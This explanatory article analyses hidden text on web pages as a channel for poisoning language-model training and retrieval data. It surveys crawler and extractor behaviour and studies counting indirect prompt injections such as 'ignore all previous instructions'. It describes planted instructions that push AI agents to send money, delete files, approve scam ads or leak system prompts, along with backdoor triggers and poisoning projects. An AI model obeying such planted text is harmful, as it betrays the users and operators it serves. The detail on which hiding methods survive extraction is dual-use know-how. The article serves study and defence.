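# Hidden text in web-scale corpora as a channel for data poisoning

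## How does text that people cannot see get from a web page into a model?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in web text at two times. Developers first train a model on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from web pages. Later, when somebody asks the finished model a question, a search system may find more pages and send them to the model with the question. In both cases, software reads nearly all of the text, and it does not receive the same text as a person who opens the page in a browser. The difference is hidden content, which is text that a program receives from a page or file but a person viewing it does not see.

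Much hidden content is harmless, and some of it helps people, such as labels that software reads aloud to blind users. It becomes a security problem because it can conceal data poisoning, which means planting content in training or retrieval data so that a model behaves as the planter wants. A website's owner or readers are less likely to notice and delete planted text if it is hidden. Whether hidden text reaches a model depends on the software between the page and the model.

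### What a browser does

When a browser requests a page, the web server sends back headers, a few lines of technical information, and a body, which is usually HTML. HTML is text with tags that mark parts of it as headings, paragraphs or links. The browser then fetches the page's stylesheets, which set the colour, size and position of each element and can hide an element completely. It also runs the page's scripts, small programs that may add text, remove it, or hold it back until someone clicks. Rendering is the process of turning HTML, stylesheets and scripts into the page a person sees.

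A program that reads HTML directly does not apply stylesheets or run scripts. It gets every paragraph in the file, including any that a stylesheet would hide, but misses anything a script would add. Google's search crawler long read only the raw text of the response, according to Google's *Understanding web pages better* (2014). Google began running scripts and applying stylesheets because the crawler was missing valuable content that scripts produced, though it said this was hard to do at the scale of the web.

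Many AI crawlers do not render pages. Vercel's *The rise of the AI crawler*, an older study of server logs, found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, ByteDance and Perplexity did not, while those of Google and Apple did. It also found no rendering by CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most open training datasets. Writesonic's *AI Crawler Study*, a small test by a software vendor, found that AI assistants received text that a stylesheet had hidden. The two sources disagree about Gemini. Vercel says it uses Google's full rendering, but Writesonic found that it fetched raw HTML. Both could be right if Google uses one program to build its index and another to open a page on request.

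Rendering a page does not remove text that people cannot see, such as white text on a white background, so a crawler that renders pages can still collect it unless the crawler also tests whether text is visible. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. To determine which instructions a visitor could see, they loaded each page in Chrome, waited 30 seconds for its scripts, found the text, and tested whether it was too small, too faint, cut off or underneath something else.

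### Five kinds of hidden content

Styling can hide text that the browser still processes. The standard example is white text on a white page. Google's spam rules for website owners also list text behind an image, text positioned off the screen, and text with a font size or opacity of zero. The rules allow hidden text in tabs, folding sections, slideshows, and tooltips, as well as text for screen readers. Honest designers and spammers use many of the same stylesheet commands, so the command alone is weak evidence of the purpose.

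Some markup never appears on screen, whatever the styling. Programmers leave comments in HTML. Meta tags describe the page for search engines and link previews, and structured data restates facts such as a product's price in a form that machines can parse. Servers also send response headers before the page itself, and Khodayari and colleagues found site operators putting instructions for AI systems in a header they had invented, X-AI. Text in these places often does not reach a model. Software that keeps only the words of the page drops the headers, and none of the six assistants in Writesonic's test could report the structured data or the meta description.

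Individual characters can also look different to a reader than they do to a program. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a numeric code, includes characters that are normally invisible. A zero-width space in the middle of "password" doesn't change how the word looks, but it makes the word a different string to a program. A lookalike character, or homoglyph, is visible but has a different code from the character it resembles, as with Cyrillic а and Latin a. Search Engine Journal described an experiment by Federico Torrielli and colleagues in which hidden text in a manuscript got ChatGPT to include Cyrillic lookalikes in its review, as a watermark to expose reviewers who had used AI. It worked in 94 percent of runs. Stripping out the markup doesn't remove these characters, because they are part of the text.

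With cloaking, the server sends a crawler a different page from the one people get. Google's example is a site that shows search engines a page about travel destinations and shows visitors a page about discount drugs. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) explains that a server can recognise a crawler by comparing the visitor's network address with a list of known crawlers or by reading the name that the visiting program gives in its request. Cloaking can also mislead researchers. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site could send instructions only to particular AI agents and a clean page to Common Crawl, so a study of Common Crawl would miss the instructions.

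Extraction artefacts are text that software creates by accident when it reads the source. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, noticed that one widely used tool sometimes merges the columns of a table, so that entries that are separate on the page run together in the output. Wrong guesses about character encoding also produce artefacts. Common Crawl acknowledged such problems in its own plain text in a mailing-list reply by Sebastian, *WARC to WET transformation (HTML to plain text)*. Artefacts matter to anyone looking for planted text because they too are strings that no visitor saw.

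### Hidden keywords and search engines

Long before language models existed, people hid text in web pages to manipulate search engines. Early engines scored a page partly by how often it contained the words of a query, so repeating "cheap cameras" a few hundred times could raise a page's ranking, and hiding the repetition kept visitors from seeing it. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, their 1998 description of the Google prototype, Brin and Page wrote that metadata had largely failed in web search because people abused any text that users did not see. Google (2009) confirmed that it had ignored one such field, the keywords meta tag, for many years. Sites that hide text or cloak pages may also rank lower in Google or disappear from its results, and the rules now cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search. Builders of training corpora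 can easily ignore abused fields too, but they have no ranking to lower, so they can only penalize a page by removing it.

### The training route

Suppose someone hides a sentence in an ordinary article by making it white on a white background. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, may not visit the page. It fetches about three billion pages in each crawl, prioritises sites near the centre of the web's network of links, and obeys robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may fetch on a site. If CCBot does fetch the page, it saves the server's full response in a WARC file, including the hidden sentence, the HTML comments and the HTTP headers.

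WARC files permanently keep the text of a crawled page, even if the live page later changes. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues revisited the pages that had carried AI instructions in their HTML elements, most of them from an October 2025 crawl. In about a third of cases, the instruction was no longer on the live page. The archived copies still contain it, and a developer may build a corpus from them years later.

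Software called an extractor then turns the page's HTML into plain text. Common Crawl runs its own extractor and publishes the output as WET files, which older datasets such as C4 used. Li and colleagues report that the makers of newer datasets mostly run their own choice of extractor on the WARC files instead, using trafilatura for FineWeb, resiliparse for DCLM and jusText for Nemotron-CC. These tools are designed to keep the article and drop menus and other clutter, using rules about tags, the length of a block of text or its share of links. They do not render the page, and their rules differ, so a hidden sentence may survive one tool and not another. A sentence that survives loses the styling that hid it, so nothing in the extracted text shows that it was ever hidden.

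The text is then filtered. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters used to build Dolma 3, a large open corpus. Simple rules discard documents that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, or that come from blocked addresses. A language classifier keeps the English documents, another classifier scores them for quality, and deduplication removes copies. These steps all apply to whole documents, so one hidden sentence in a long, well-written article probably has little effect on whether the article is kept. The chance that a piece of planted text gets through every stage into the final corpus is called its inclusion probability.

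A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and replaces each with a number. A word with a zero-width space or a Cyrillic letter inside it usually yields different tokens from the ordinary word, unless an earlier step has cleaned it. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in the corpus from the ones before it, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions, using the hidden sentence just as it would a visible one.

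### The retrieval route

A search assistant uses web pages to answer questions. Its software fetches a page, either in advance or when a user asks a question, and extracts the text. Pages fetched in advance form the retrieval corpus, and the software indexes them so that it can find passages that match a question. For each question, it puts a few passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the developer's instructions and the user's question.

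Different products give the model a page in different forms. Khodayari and colleagues tested four: plain text, HTML with its tags, the raw server response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the rendered page. Plain text carries the least information about what a visitor would have seen, while HTML at least preserves the tag that marks a comment.

Hidden text also takes effect faster through retrieval than through pretraining, and is faster to remove. It can reach a prompt seconds after a page is published, and it stops doing so once the owner cleans the page and the system fetches it again. The effects of text used in pretraining stay in the model, and Graf and colleagues note that removing them may require training a new model from scratch.

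### Where a person might look

Somebody could notice the hidden text at a few points. The site's owner could read the page source. Corpus builders look at samples, and Li and colleagues report that such inspection, along with benchmark scores, guided the choice of extractors. Auditors can search a finished corpus. The user of a search assistant can open the pages it cites, but the browser will hide the text from that user too.

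A person reading one page a minute without sleeping would need about 5,700 years to finish a single Common Crawl release. NVIDIA's *Common Crawl*, a manual for the company's data-preparation software, divides the path from archive to text into four steps, all carried out by programs: listing the files, downloading them, decoding the records and extracting the text.

People sometimes catch hidden text, usually by its side effects. In July 2026, a man who was suing a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion that contained instructions to AI systems in three-point white type. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes the court's explanation that it found the instructions after a staff member noticed more white space in the pleadings than in the plaintiff's other ones. That white space was visible only in the laid-out document, and an extractor would have removed it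 while keeping the hidden words.

### Instructions, claims and triggers

The Connecticut filing was an attempt at indirect prompt injection, which means placing an instruction in outside content that a model will read while doing a task for someone else. If such an instruction works, it takes effect when the model reads it. The developer's instructions and the outside text arrive in the same prompt, and Khodayari and colleagues explain that many applications cannot reliably separate them.

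The same sentence has a different effect in a pretraining corpus. During pretraining the model has no task to hijack, so it does not carry out the instruction and only learns that such sentences occur on web pages. Someone who wants to change a model through training therefore plants a claim or a pattern, usually many times over. Graf and colleagues wrote short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into the pretraining data of small models. When tested on similar texts held out of training, the models had shifted towards the favoured company.

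A planted pattern can also teach a model a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase, called the trigger. For example, a model might answer normally on every subject but produce gibberish whenever a particular name is mentioned, so testers who never type that name will not find the fault.

The distinction between instructions and claims is less clear when a model reads a document in use than when it trains on one. Mohan Zhang and co-authors studied 196,682 résumés and found that more than 90 percent of the hidden insertions contained no command, according to Search Engine Journal. They were blocks of keywords, much like the ones spammers once wrote for search engines. The form of the text matters more in training. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before they train on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, the rewriting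 removed the effect of repeated instructions and nonsense strings but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

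## How common is hidden text aimed at AI, and who writes it?

Instructions to AI systems are easier to count than planted claims because their writers reuse a few phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions". In the largest count so far, from April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues found such instructions on roughly one web page in 125,000.

### How the researchers counted

They processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release, which came to 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is a named server, such as a site's main address or one of its subdomains. Running a language model over that much text would have cost too much, so they searched for fixed phrases. They collected phrases from earlier research and public reports, then swapped in other wordings ("forget" for "ignore", "commands" for "instructions"), which gave them 3,963 phrases in total.

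The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, and more than half were false alarms such as tutorials, documentation and news stories about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped matches with the same phrase, surroundings and position, then judged each group by hand, opening individual pages when they couldn't decide from the group alone. They reasonably accepted matches in response headers without this review, since no standard header contains such phrases. That left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

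Khodayari and colleagues then added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan the internet by network address, so they find servers that no page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The added searches returned only matching servers and not a count of those that didn't match, so only the Common Crawl figures measure how common the practice is. Most of the study's other results describe the combined set.

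The instructions are rare, and most of them repeat a small number of wordings. The researchers grouped near-identical wordings into templates, and 54 templates account for 95 percent of the instructions. The ten templates found on the most pages account for nearly three-quarters, and five of those ten appear on only one or two hosts each. Another of the ten, an instruction to return a fixed string forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all the hosts in the combined set, and nearly always once per host. A response header named X-LLM appears on 1,017 hosts. These counts are so close that the instruction and the header probably come from the same deployment, perhaps one operator with many servers or the default setting of one product. If so, far fewer than 2,042 people or organisations separately decided to address AI systems this way.

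Site operators wrote about 81 percent of the instructions in Common Crawl. Most of the rest came from people who post job adverts or listings on other people's platforms, and under 2 percent came from comments and other user posts. The practice is rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and most concentrated among domains ranked between 100,000 and one million.

### What a phrase search misses

A false statement about a product would match none of the 3,963 phrases. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. A day is too short for a developer to train and release a new model, so the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching the web, not through training data as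 Schneier's title suggests. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reported that DuckDuckGo's AI summary said President Trump had died of rabies, partly because protesters in a Reddit group had been posting a false story about the vice president. Neither story contained an instruction or needed to be hidden.

The search also misses instructions in other languages, in images, in disguised spelling and on pages behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound, which is correct for explicit instructions written mostly in English. It doesn't measure planted claims or keywords, which may be far more common than instructions, as keywords were in the résumés that Mohan Zhang and co-authors studied.

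### Where the instructions sit

| Carrier | Instructions | Share of all 15,387 |
|---|---:|---:|
| HTTP response headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| HTML elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments in HTML, scripts or XML | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% |

The most common header is X-AI, with 6,535 instructions, and a few headers, such as X-ChatGPT, are aimed at one company's products. The structured data is mostly the blocks that sites already write for search engines. Some of the metadata is the text that social networks and messaging apps copy into link previews, so an instruction there can appear where nobody has opened the page.

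Text extraction drops the headers, so the smaller number found in the body of the page is a better starting point than the 15,387 figure for judging the risk to training data.

### How hidden are they?

Khodayari and colleagues classed 87 percent of the instructions as not visible. Most of that figure is reliable, because 70 percent of the instructions were in headers, structured data, comments and metadata, which browsers do not display on the page. The other 17 percentage points come from instructions in HTML elements and depend on how the researchers defined "visible".

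In January 2026, researchers loaded the pages that had contained those 4,608 instructions. They found 2,703 hidden and 236 visible, while 1,583 were no longer on the page and 86 were on pages that would not load. The 87 percent figure covers instructions known to be hidden. Nobody could check most of the other 13 percent, so they should not be assumed to be visible to visitors.

Two of the tests could count readable text as hidden. One used the contrast ratio, which compares the brightness of text with that of its background and runs from 1 for identical colours to 21 for black on white. The researchers counted anything below 4.5 as hidden. Web accessibility guidelines set that minimum so that people with poor eyesight can read the text. Most people can easily read a common mid-grey on white, which has a ratio of about 4.48. The contrast test caught 2,397 instructions, more than any other.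 The second test caught a further 1,802 that lay outside the part of the page visible in the browser window, which may include footers that a visitor could reach by scrolling. Only 281 used stylesheet commands that hide an element completely, and 20 were fully transparent.

Many instructions failed several tests at once. The most common combination was tiny, low-contrast text underneath something else, and nobody could read it. It is therefore unclear from the totals how many of the 2,703 were legible. But even if all of them were, the share of instructions that visitors could not see would fall only to 70 percent.

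Most hidden text on the web belongs to collapsed menus, sections that open with a click and labels for screen readers, and has nothing to do with AI. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility may be a useful signal for detecting injected instructions. It probably is when the text also contains a suspicious phrase, but on its own it would mostly flag harmless text such as menus. They did not count harmless hidden text, but if only one page in a hundred had any, which is surely too low, their sample would contain 12 million such pages, more than a thousand for every page with an injected instruction.

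### What the instructions ask for

The researchers sorted the instructions by apparent purpose and allowed more than one label each, so the rows below overlap.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Random numbers, endless repetition, sometimes a destructive command |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | No training on the page, no reuse of personal details |
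| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | A telltale phrase in the reply, or a visit to a trap address |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | A new task with no evident aim |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, citations, links, a top score for a job applicant |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | The system prompt or secret keys |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive. That division is doubtful because at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must carry instructions of both kinds. In one of the study's examples, the writer asks for random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains on the site gives up their own intellectual property. The writer is plainly using the nonsense to keep scrapers out. Annoyed site owners probably wrote a lot of what the table calls disruption, although the single template on a thousand hosts strongly affects these counts too.

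Promotional instructions most resemble ordinary search spam. They include 1,040 to promote a product or page, 542 to cite the page as a source and 502 to write only positive reviews. Job applicants account for 48, though a scan of public web pages would miss nearly all résumés. Very few instructions attempt data theft, the threat that security writers worry about most.

### How long they stay

Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive to find out how old the instructions were. Of the pages with a copy from three months before, 93 percent already had an instruction. The figure was 77 percent at six months and 66 percent at twelve.

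These numbers cover only instructions that were still present in October 2025. The sample excludes pages that carried one in the spring but dropped it by autumn, so a typical instruction may not last as long as the numbers suggest. The disappearances that the researchers found in January also support this. Both results make sense if server settings stay unchanged for years while job adverts and other listings expire.

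### Reports from Google and Palo Alto Networks

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a report on its search of Common Crawl. Its staff searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had the Gemini model judge whether each passage seemed out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand. They too found that most matches came from people writing about prompt injection. The genuine instructions included pranks, such as a request to change the assistant's tone, and attempts by businesses to win recommendations. Some were helpful, such as one site author's request that AI summarisers add relevant context for readers. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete a user's files, which it judged crude.

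The most quoted number in Google's report is a 32 percent rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute counts, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, a single site can account for more than a thousand instructions. If Google's data are similar, one new site could produce much of the increase. The rise is some evidence of growing interest, but not enough to establish a trend.

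Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a different mix in the company's own monitoring data (*Fooling AI Agents*, March 2026). The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5 percent). Visible plain text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8 percent, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that a visitor would see only 1.5 percent of the instructions they found.

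Part of that gap arises because the two studies define hidden text differently. Unit 42 counts text in a page's footer as visible, and two of its twelve published cases are footers, while the other study's window test could class the same text as hidden. Unit 42 also has no separate category for response headers, where the other study found half of its instructions. The samples also differ, since a security company's monitoring is more likely to pick up scams than a general archive is. I would trust the archive study on how common the practice is and Unit 42 on what the more serious cases look like.

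The most elaborate of those was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it, using tiny text, transparent text, encoded text and text that a script assembled after a delay. Counts based only on the HTML the server sends would miss the delayed text, which appears there as an encoded string rather than a readable instruction. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled an ad reviewer in real use. Other pages in its report tried to make AI agents send money, donate or buy running shoes. A more harmless example was a web designer's blog that asked AI readers to print "cabbage" five million times.

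Security firms disagree slightly about how organised this activity is. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint's researchers saw the same templates on several domains and took them as a sign of organised tooling. Copying would produce the same pattern, since anyone can paste a well-known phrase into a page. Khodayari and colleagues say their own data do not show coordination.

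### Pages that only crawlers meet

All the text described so far was on pages that people can open, but some sites prepare pages that only crawlers are likely to receive.

Cloaking is the simplest way. Neither large count can show how often it happens, because a cloaking site may have sent Common Crawl the clean page. Measuring it would mean requesting the same pages under several user agents (the names programs give when they request a page) and comparing the results. Khodayari and colleagues did only a small check of this sort. When an instruction had disappeared from a page, they reopened the page in an ordinary browser window, in case the site treated automated browsers differently.

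Cloaking by name also fails against crawlers that misidentify themselves. In *Feeding the Crawlers*, a talk at a July meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the engineer Dan Silvers (2026) described catching Alibaba's Qwen crawler in a trap he ran for bots. He said its traffic identified itself as Chrome on a phone and gave Google as the referring site.

Silvers built a website for a company that does not exist. Its archive has tens of billions of possible addresses, and the server generates each page only when a crawler requests it. Each address seeds a random number generator that picks passages from prepared lists, so the same address always returns the same page and the site looks stable. In five months it answered a billion requests for 969 million different addresses. This single site therefore served about 80% as many addresses as the 1.2 billion in the Common Crawl study.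 The Qwen crawler made 248 million of the requests, OpenAI's GPTBot 151 million, Tencent's crawler 97 million and Anthropic's ClaudeBot 63 million.

A person could open any of these pages, but hardly anyone would. Silvers measured what crawlers downloaded, and companies may discard much of that before training. Still, the experiment shows that several large crawlers either did not quickly detect that the site was endless or kept downloading anyway.

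Other traps are openly meant to do harm. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, is a "tarpit" program that slowly feeds a crawler an endless maze of pages. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* notes that the use of Nepenthes is hard to measure because site owners have reason not to announce it. Google found an instruction that lured AI readers to a page of text that never finished loading. Silvers mentions a journal of fictional scholarly articles meant to contaminate training data and search results.

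The Poison Fountain project began in January 2026. According to Futurism, it gives site owners links to hide in their pages, and a crawler that follows one receives a nearly endless supply of computer code with deliberate errors. Only the link is hidden. The code arrives as ordinary text, so a filter that checked the code's page for styling that hides text would find nothing. An insider told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Futurism questioned how widely site owners would adopt it and whether it would work, since AI companies may be able to filter out the bad code.

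One of the milder versions, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, is an unaffiliated add-on for forum software that by default marks its poisoned pages as off limits in robots.txt, so only crawlers that ignore the file will find them. Common Crawl follows robots.txt, so its archive and any corpus built from it should contain none of these pages. The studies by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues would have missed them for the same reason.

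Separate pages for machines can also be legitimate. Unit 42 offers its article on instructions aimed at AI in Markdown, a plain-text format that programs can read easily. That version opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not follow them. The Effective Altruism Forum has a copy of at least one post at an address whose name suggests a separate server for bots. Such copies let software read an article without having to separate it from the page's menus. But few people look at them, so if the machine version came to differ from the human one, by accident or on purpose, readers might not notice for a long time.

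### Motives and objections

Site owners mostly complain about cost. *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (2026) describes bots from Meta and Anthropic flooding a personal site with pointless requests, and says that most bots ignore robots.txt. Silvers's logs give some support to the claim about robots.txt. GPTBot requested the file only five times in several months, out of 151 million requests, while ClaudeBot requested it about 245,000 times. However, how often a crawler reads the file is only a rough guide to whether it obeys it.

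Site owners also fear losing advertising and licensing income. In a June 2026 article on Techdirt, Tori Noble accepts that these worries are understandable and that AI bots can slow sites or knock them offline. But Noble objects to blocking all automated access, because journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive also depend on it. Traps can do the same harm, since a maze built for careless AI scrapers will also catch archivists whose crawlers are careless.

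Another objection is that the instructions don't control much in practice. More than half of those Khodayari and colleagues found contain no clear rule about access and simply try to spoil the output. The researchers see this as a sign that site owners need a better way to state their terms to machines, and ask whether robots.txt is expressive enough. That seems right to me, though a more expressive file wouldn't stop crawlers that ignore the current one.

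Marketers want their products to appear in AI answers, and some have automated the work. Google found one long promotional instruction that seemed to come from a search-optimisation tool. The objection, as with search spam, is that readers get an advertisement presented as a neutral answer. Outright attackers want money or access. They are the group most likely to use cloaking, so they are probably the most undercounted.

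Protesters want to damage the models themselves. Poison Fountain's makers write on their website that they want to "inflict damage" on machine intelligence, which they consider a threat to the human species. The insider who spoke to The Register argued that regulation cannot stop a technology that has already spread around the world. Other protesters object to the use of creative work without permission, or are tired of crawlers. The maker of Nepenthes told Ars Technica, "Let's fight back, even if it's not successful." AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that the Reddit group had 46,000 followers in August, seven months after it began.

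Critics who share the protesters' grievances still doubt the method. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, finds it hard to regard poisoning as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that poisoning may harm other people, because the specialised models that hospitals and banks use often have narrower training data and fewer checks than a commercial chatbot. It also points out that false information worsens the unreliability that AI's critics complain about.

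*Mess AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for corrupting training data to slow AI down. It says small groups can do this without the international agreement that a pause would need, but concedes that this is also a danger, since one group can go ahead even if most others think it harmful. It adds that the successful projects are probably secret, because developers can easily remove the data from projects they know about.

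## Which hidden text survives the conversion from HTML to plain text?

Hidden text enters a pretraining corpus only if the extractor keeps it. The common extractors drop HTML comments, page metadata and nearly all structured data, because these aren't part of the page's running text. They usually keep a paragraph that a separate stylesheet hides, because in the HTML it looks like any other paragraph. Extractors differ mainly in whether they keep paragraphs whose own tags mark them as hidden.

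Most of the AI instructions that Khodayari and colleagues counted were in response headers, which ordinary text extraction leaves out, although it wasn't designed to filter instructions. The rest were in HTML elements such as paragraphs, and whether they survive depends on the extraction tool.

### How the tools choose text

| Method | Large datasets that used it | Basis for choosing text |
|---|---|---|
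| WET conversion | C4, RedPajama, the first Dolma | Nearly all text between the tags |
| Resiliparse | DCLM | Rules about tags and text patterns |
| Trafilatura | RefinedWeb, FineWeb | Patterns for finding the article, then lists of things to delete |
| jusText | The Pile, Nemotron-CC | Length, links and common words in each block |

Common Crawl's WET conversion is the least selective. It removes tags, scripts and styles and keeps almost everything else, including menus and footers. It doesn't separate the article from the rest of the page or check whether a paragraph is hidden. Li and colleagues report that the makers of newer datasets switched to other extractors to remove more clutter.

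Resiliparse has two modes. The plain mode skips scripts, stylesheets and a few other elements that browsers generally don't display, then extracts the text of everything else in the body of a page. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* manual describes this as extracting "all visible text nodes", but "visible" is misleading because the tool does not work out whether an ordinary paragraph would appear on the screen.

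The main-content mode goes further and removes menus, sidebars, footers, some advertisements and, as far as software can detect them without rendering the page, invisible elements. The manual shows the output of both modes for a sample page whose heading contains a link marked `aria-hidden="true"`, an attribute that tells screen readers to ignore an element. The plain mode keeps the link's text, and the main-content mode drops it along with the menu and the footer. A mode that doesn't render the page can use only clues in the HTML, such as an element's inline style, attributes and class names (labels that stylesheets use to select elements).

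DCLM used the main-content mode, though a reader of the manual's opening lines might expect the corpus to contain the plain mode's output. The main-content mode is also the default in NVIDIA's data-preparation software (*stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse*).

Other settings affect smaller amounts of hidden text. Resiliparse normally omits the contents of `noscript` elements, which browsers show only when scripts are off, but a developer can include them. It can also extract form fields, though in the manual's example it still leaves out a field of the type "hidden". Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* reference page also lists an option to skip elements that match a developer's own patterns, so even the plain mode could drop every element with a `hidden` attribute.

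Trafilatura first looks for the main text of a page by trying a built-in list of patterns, in order, for the part that usually contains it, until one gives a usable result. Within that part, it deletes anything on a general discard list, then images (unless the developer has switched them on), teasers for other articles, and blocks made up mostly of links. It keeps the remaining paragraphs, headings, lists, quotations, code and tables. If it finds too little text, it searches the whole page for paragraphs, quotations and tables that it missed, applying the same deletions.

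Trafilatura's discard patterns can test an element's attributes, so they can catch an inline `display:none`, the usual CSS declaration for hiding an element completely. Trafilatura probably drops such elements, and those with `aria-hidden`, when its own rules produce the final text. But it can also fall back on other extractors, including jusText, and these might keep a sentence that its own rules deleted.

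Trafilatura's usage guide says that the program includes comments by default, meaning readers' comments under an article rather than comments in the HTML code. The program also has a simpler extraction function, which Trafilatura's *Core functions* describes as targeting "text paragraphs and/or JSON metadata". JSON-LD, a common format for structured data, often contains a copy of the article's text for search engines. If a developer uses this function, or the program falls back on it for a difficult page, text from the structured data may end up in the corpus as though it were the article.

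jusText cuts the page into blocks and classifies each one as main text or clutter. It considers the block's length, how much of it consists of links, and how many of its words are stop words, very common ones such as "the" and "of". A short block takes its classification largely from its neighbours. None of these measures has anything to do with visibility, so a hidden sentence between two long paragraphs looks to jusText like part of the article.

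jusText's stop-word test would probably drop a block of hidden search keywords, because it has few stop words. NVIDIA's software adds a similar test to resiliparse, with a default threshold of 0.32, so about a third of the words must be stop words. A false claim written as an ordinary English sentence would pass easily, so these tests work better against keyword spam than against the planted claims that Graf and colleagues found could influence a model.

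### Why archived HTML does not settle what was visible

An extractor that receives only a page's HTML can't always tell whether text is hidden, because the rule that hides it may be in a separate stylesheet. Suppose two sites serve the same HTML, including a paragraph with the class name "note". One site's stylesheet gives notes a grey border, and the other's hides them. Only visitors to the first site can read the paragraph, but the extractor receives the same input from both sites and must return the same text, whatever rules it uses.

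Common Crawl collects pages but doesn't set out to fetch the stylesheets, scripts and images they refer to, so its WARC files usually contain a stylesheet's address but not its contents. Anyone who tries to download the stylesheet years later may find that it has changed or disappeared.

Some pages include their own style rules in a `style` element. The archive keeps those rules, so an extractor could in principle use them to work out which paragraphs are hidden. Resiliparse skips the contents of `style` elements, so it doesn't use them.

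Even a complete set of stylesheets wouldn't always settle whether text is hidden, because visibility can depend on the device and on what the visitor does. Many sites show one menu on phones and another on computers. The documentation for squirrelscan, a program that checks websites for faults including hidden text, lists cases that the program can't judge from a page's code. Class names such as "desktop-only" and "noprint" mark text that appears only on some screens or is left out of printed copies. Scripts may reveal a message after someone submits a form, or fade in a block when the visitor scrolls to it.

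Hiding declared on the element itself is easier to detect, but it can be misleading too. The HTML attribute `hidden` works through the browser's built-in stylesheet, which sets `display:none` on the element, as hidde.blog's *on hiding content* explains. A site's own stylesheet can override this. Unpoly's *up.element [hidden]*, part of the manual for a web-programming library, warns that the attribute doesn't hide elements with their own display rule. A page may therefore contain a paragraph marked `hidden` that is visible to readers.

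The `aria-hidden` attribute is misleading more often, because text with this attribute is visible on the screen and hidden only from screen readers (University of Illinois, *Hiding Content Techniques*). Designers often put it on decorative symbols and repeated links. An extractor that drops such text removes something most visitors could see.

Inline styles can also cause a simple rule to misidentify hidden text. Squirrelscan's documentation notes that designers make text transparent to let a coloured gradient show through the letters, which leaves the text legible. They also set a font size of zero to close small gaps between elements. Browsers ignore `left:-9999`, which appears to move text off the screen, because it has no unit.

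decruft, a less widely used extractor, shows how far a tool can go without rendering. It treats an element as hidden if its inline style sets `display:none`, `visibility:hidden` or zero opacity, if it has one of several attributes, or if it has a class name such as "hidden". But it makes exceptions. It keeps a hidden element that contains the main article, a sensible choice because some sites hide the whole page until a script has finished loading. It also makes an exception for class names that hide text only on certain screens.

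Rules like these also miss low contrast, the kind of hiding that Khodayari and colleagues' visibility tests caught most often. Low contrast is hard to find in HTML because it depends on two colours, which may be set in different places. A paragraph's tag may set its text to white, while the background colour comes from an element much further up the page or from a separate stylesheet. An extractor that deleted all white text would lose a lot of ordinary writing, since white text is normal on dark pages, but keeping it would also keep the classic form of hidden text.

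### One sentence in eight places

A hypothetical page about a small museum has several long, ordinary paragraphs. Its owner has also put one harmless sentence in eight places: "The museum opens at nine on Sundays and closes at four in the winter." Three copies are in separate paragraphs, one with an inline `display:none`, one with a `hidden` attribute and one with an `aria-hidden` attribute. A fourth is in a paragraph with the class "note", which a separate stylesheet hides. The others are in an HTML comment, an image's alt text (the description for people who can't see the image), the page's meta description and a block of JSON-LD.

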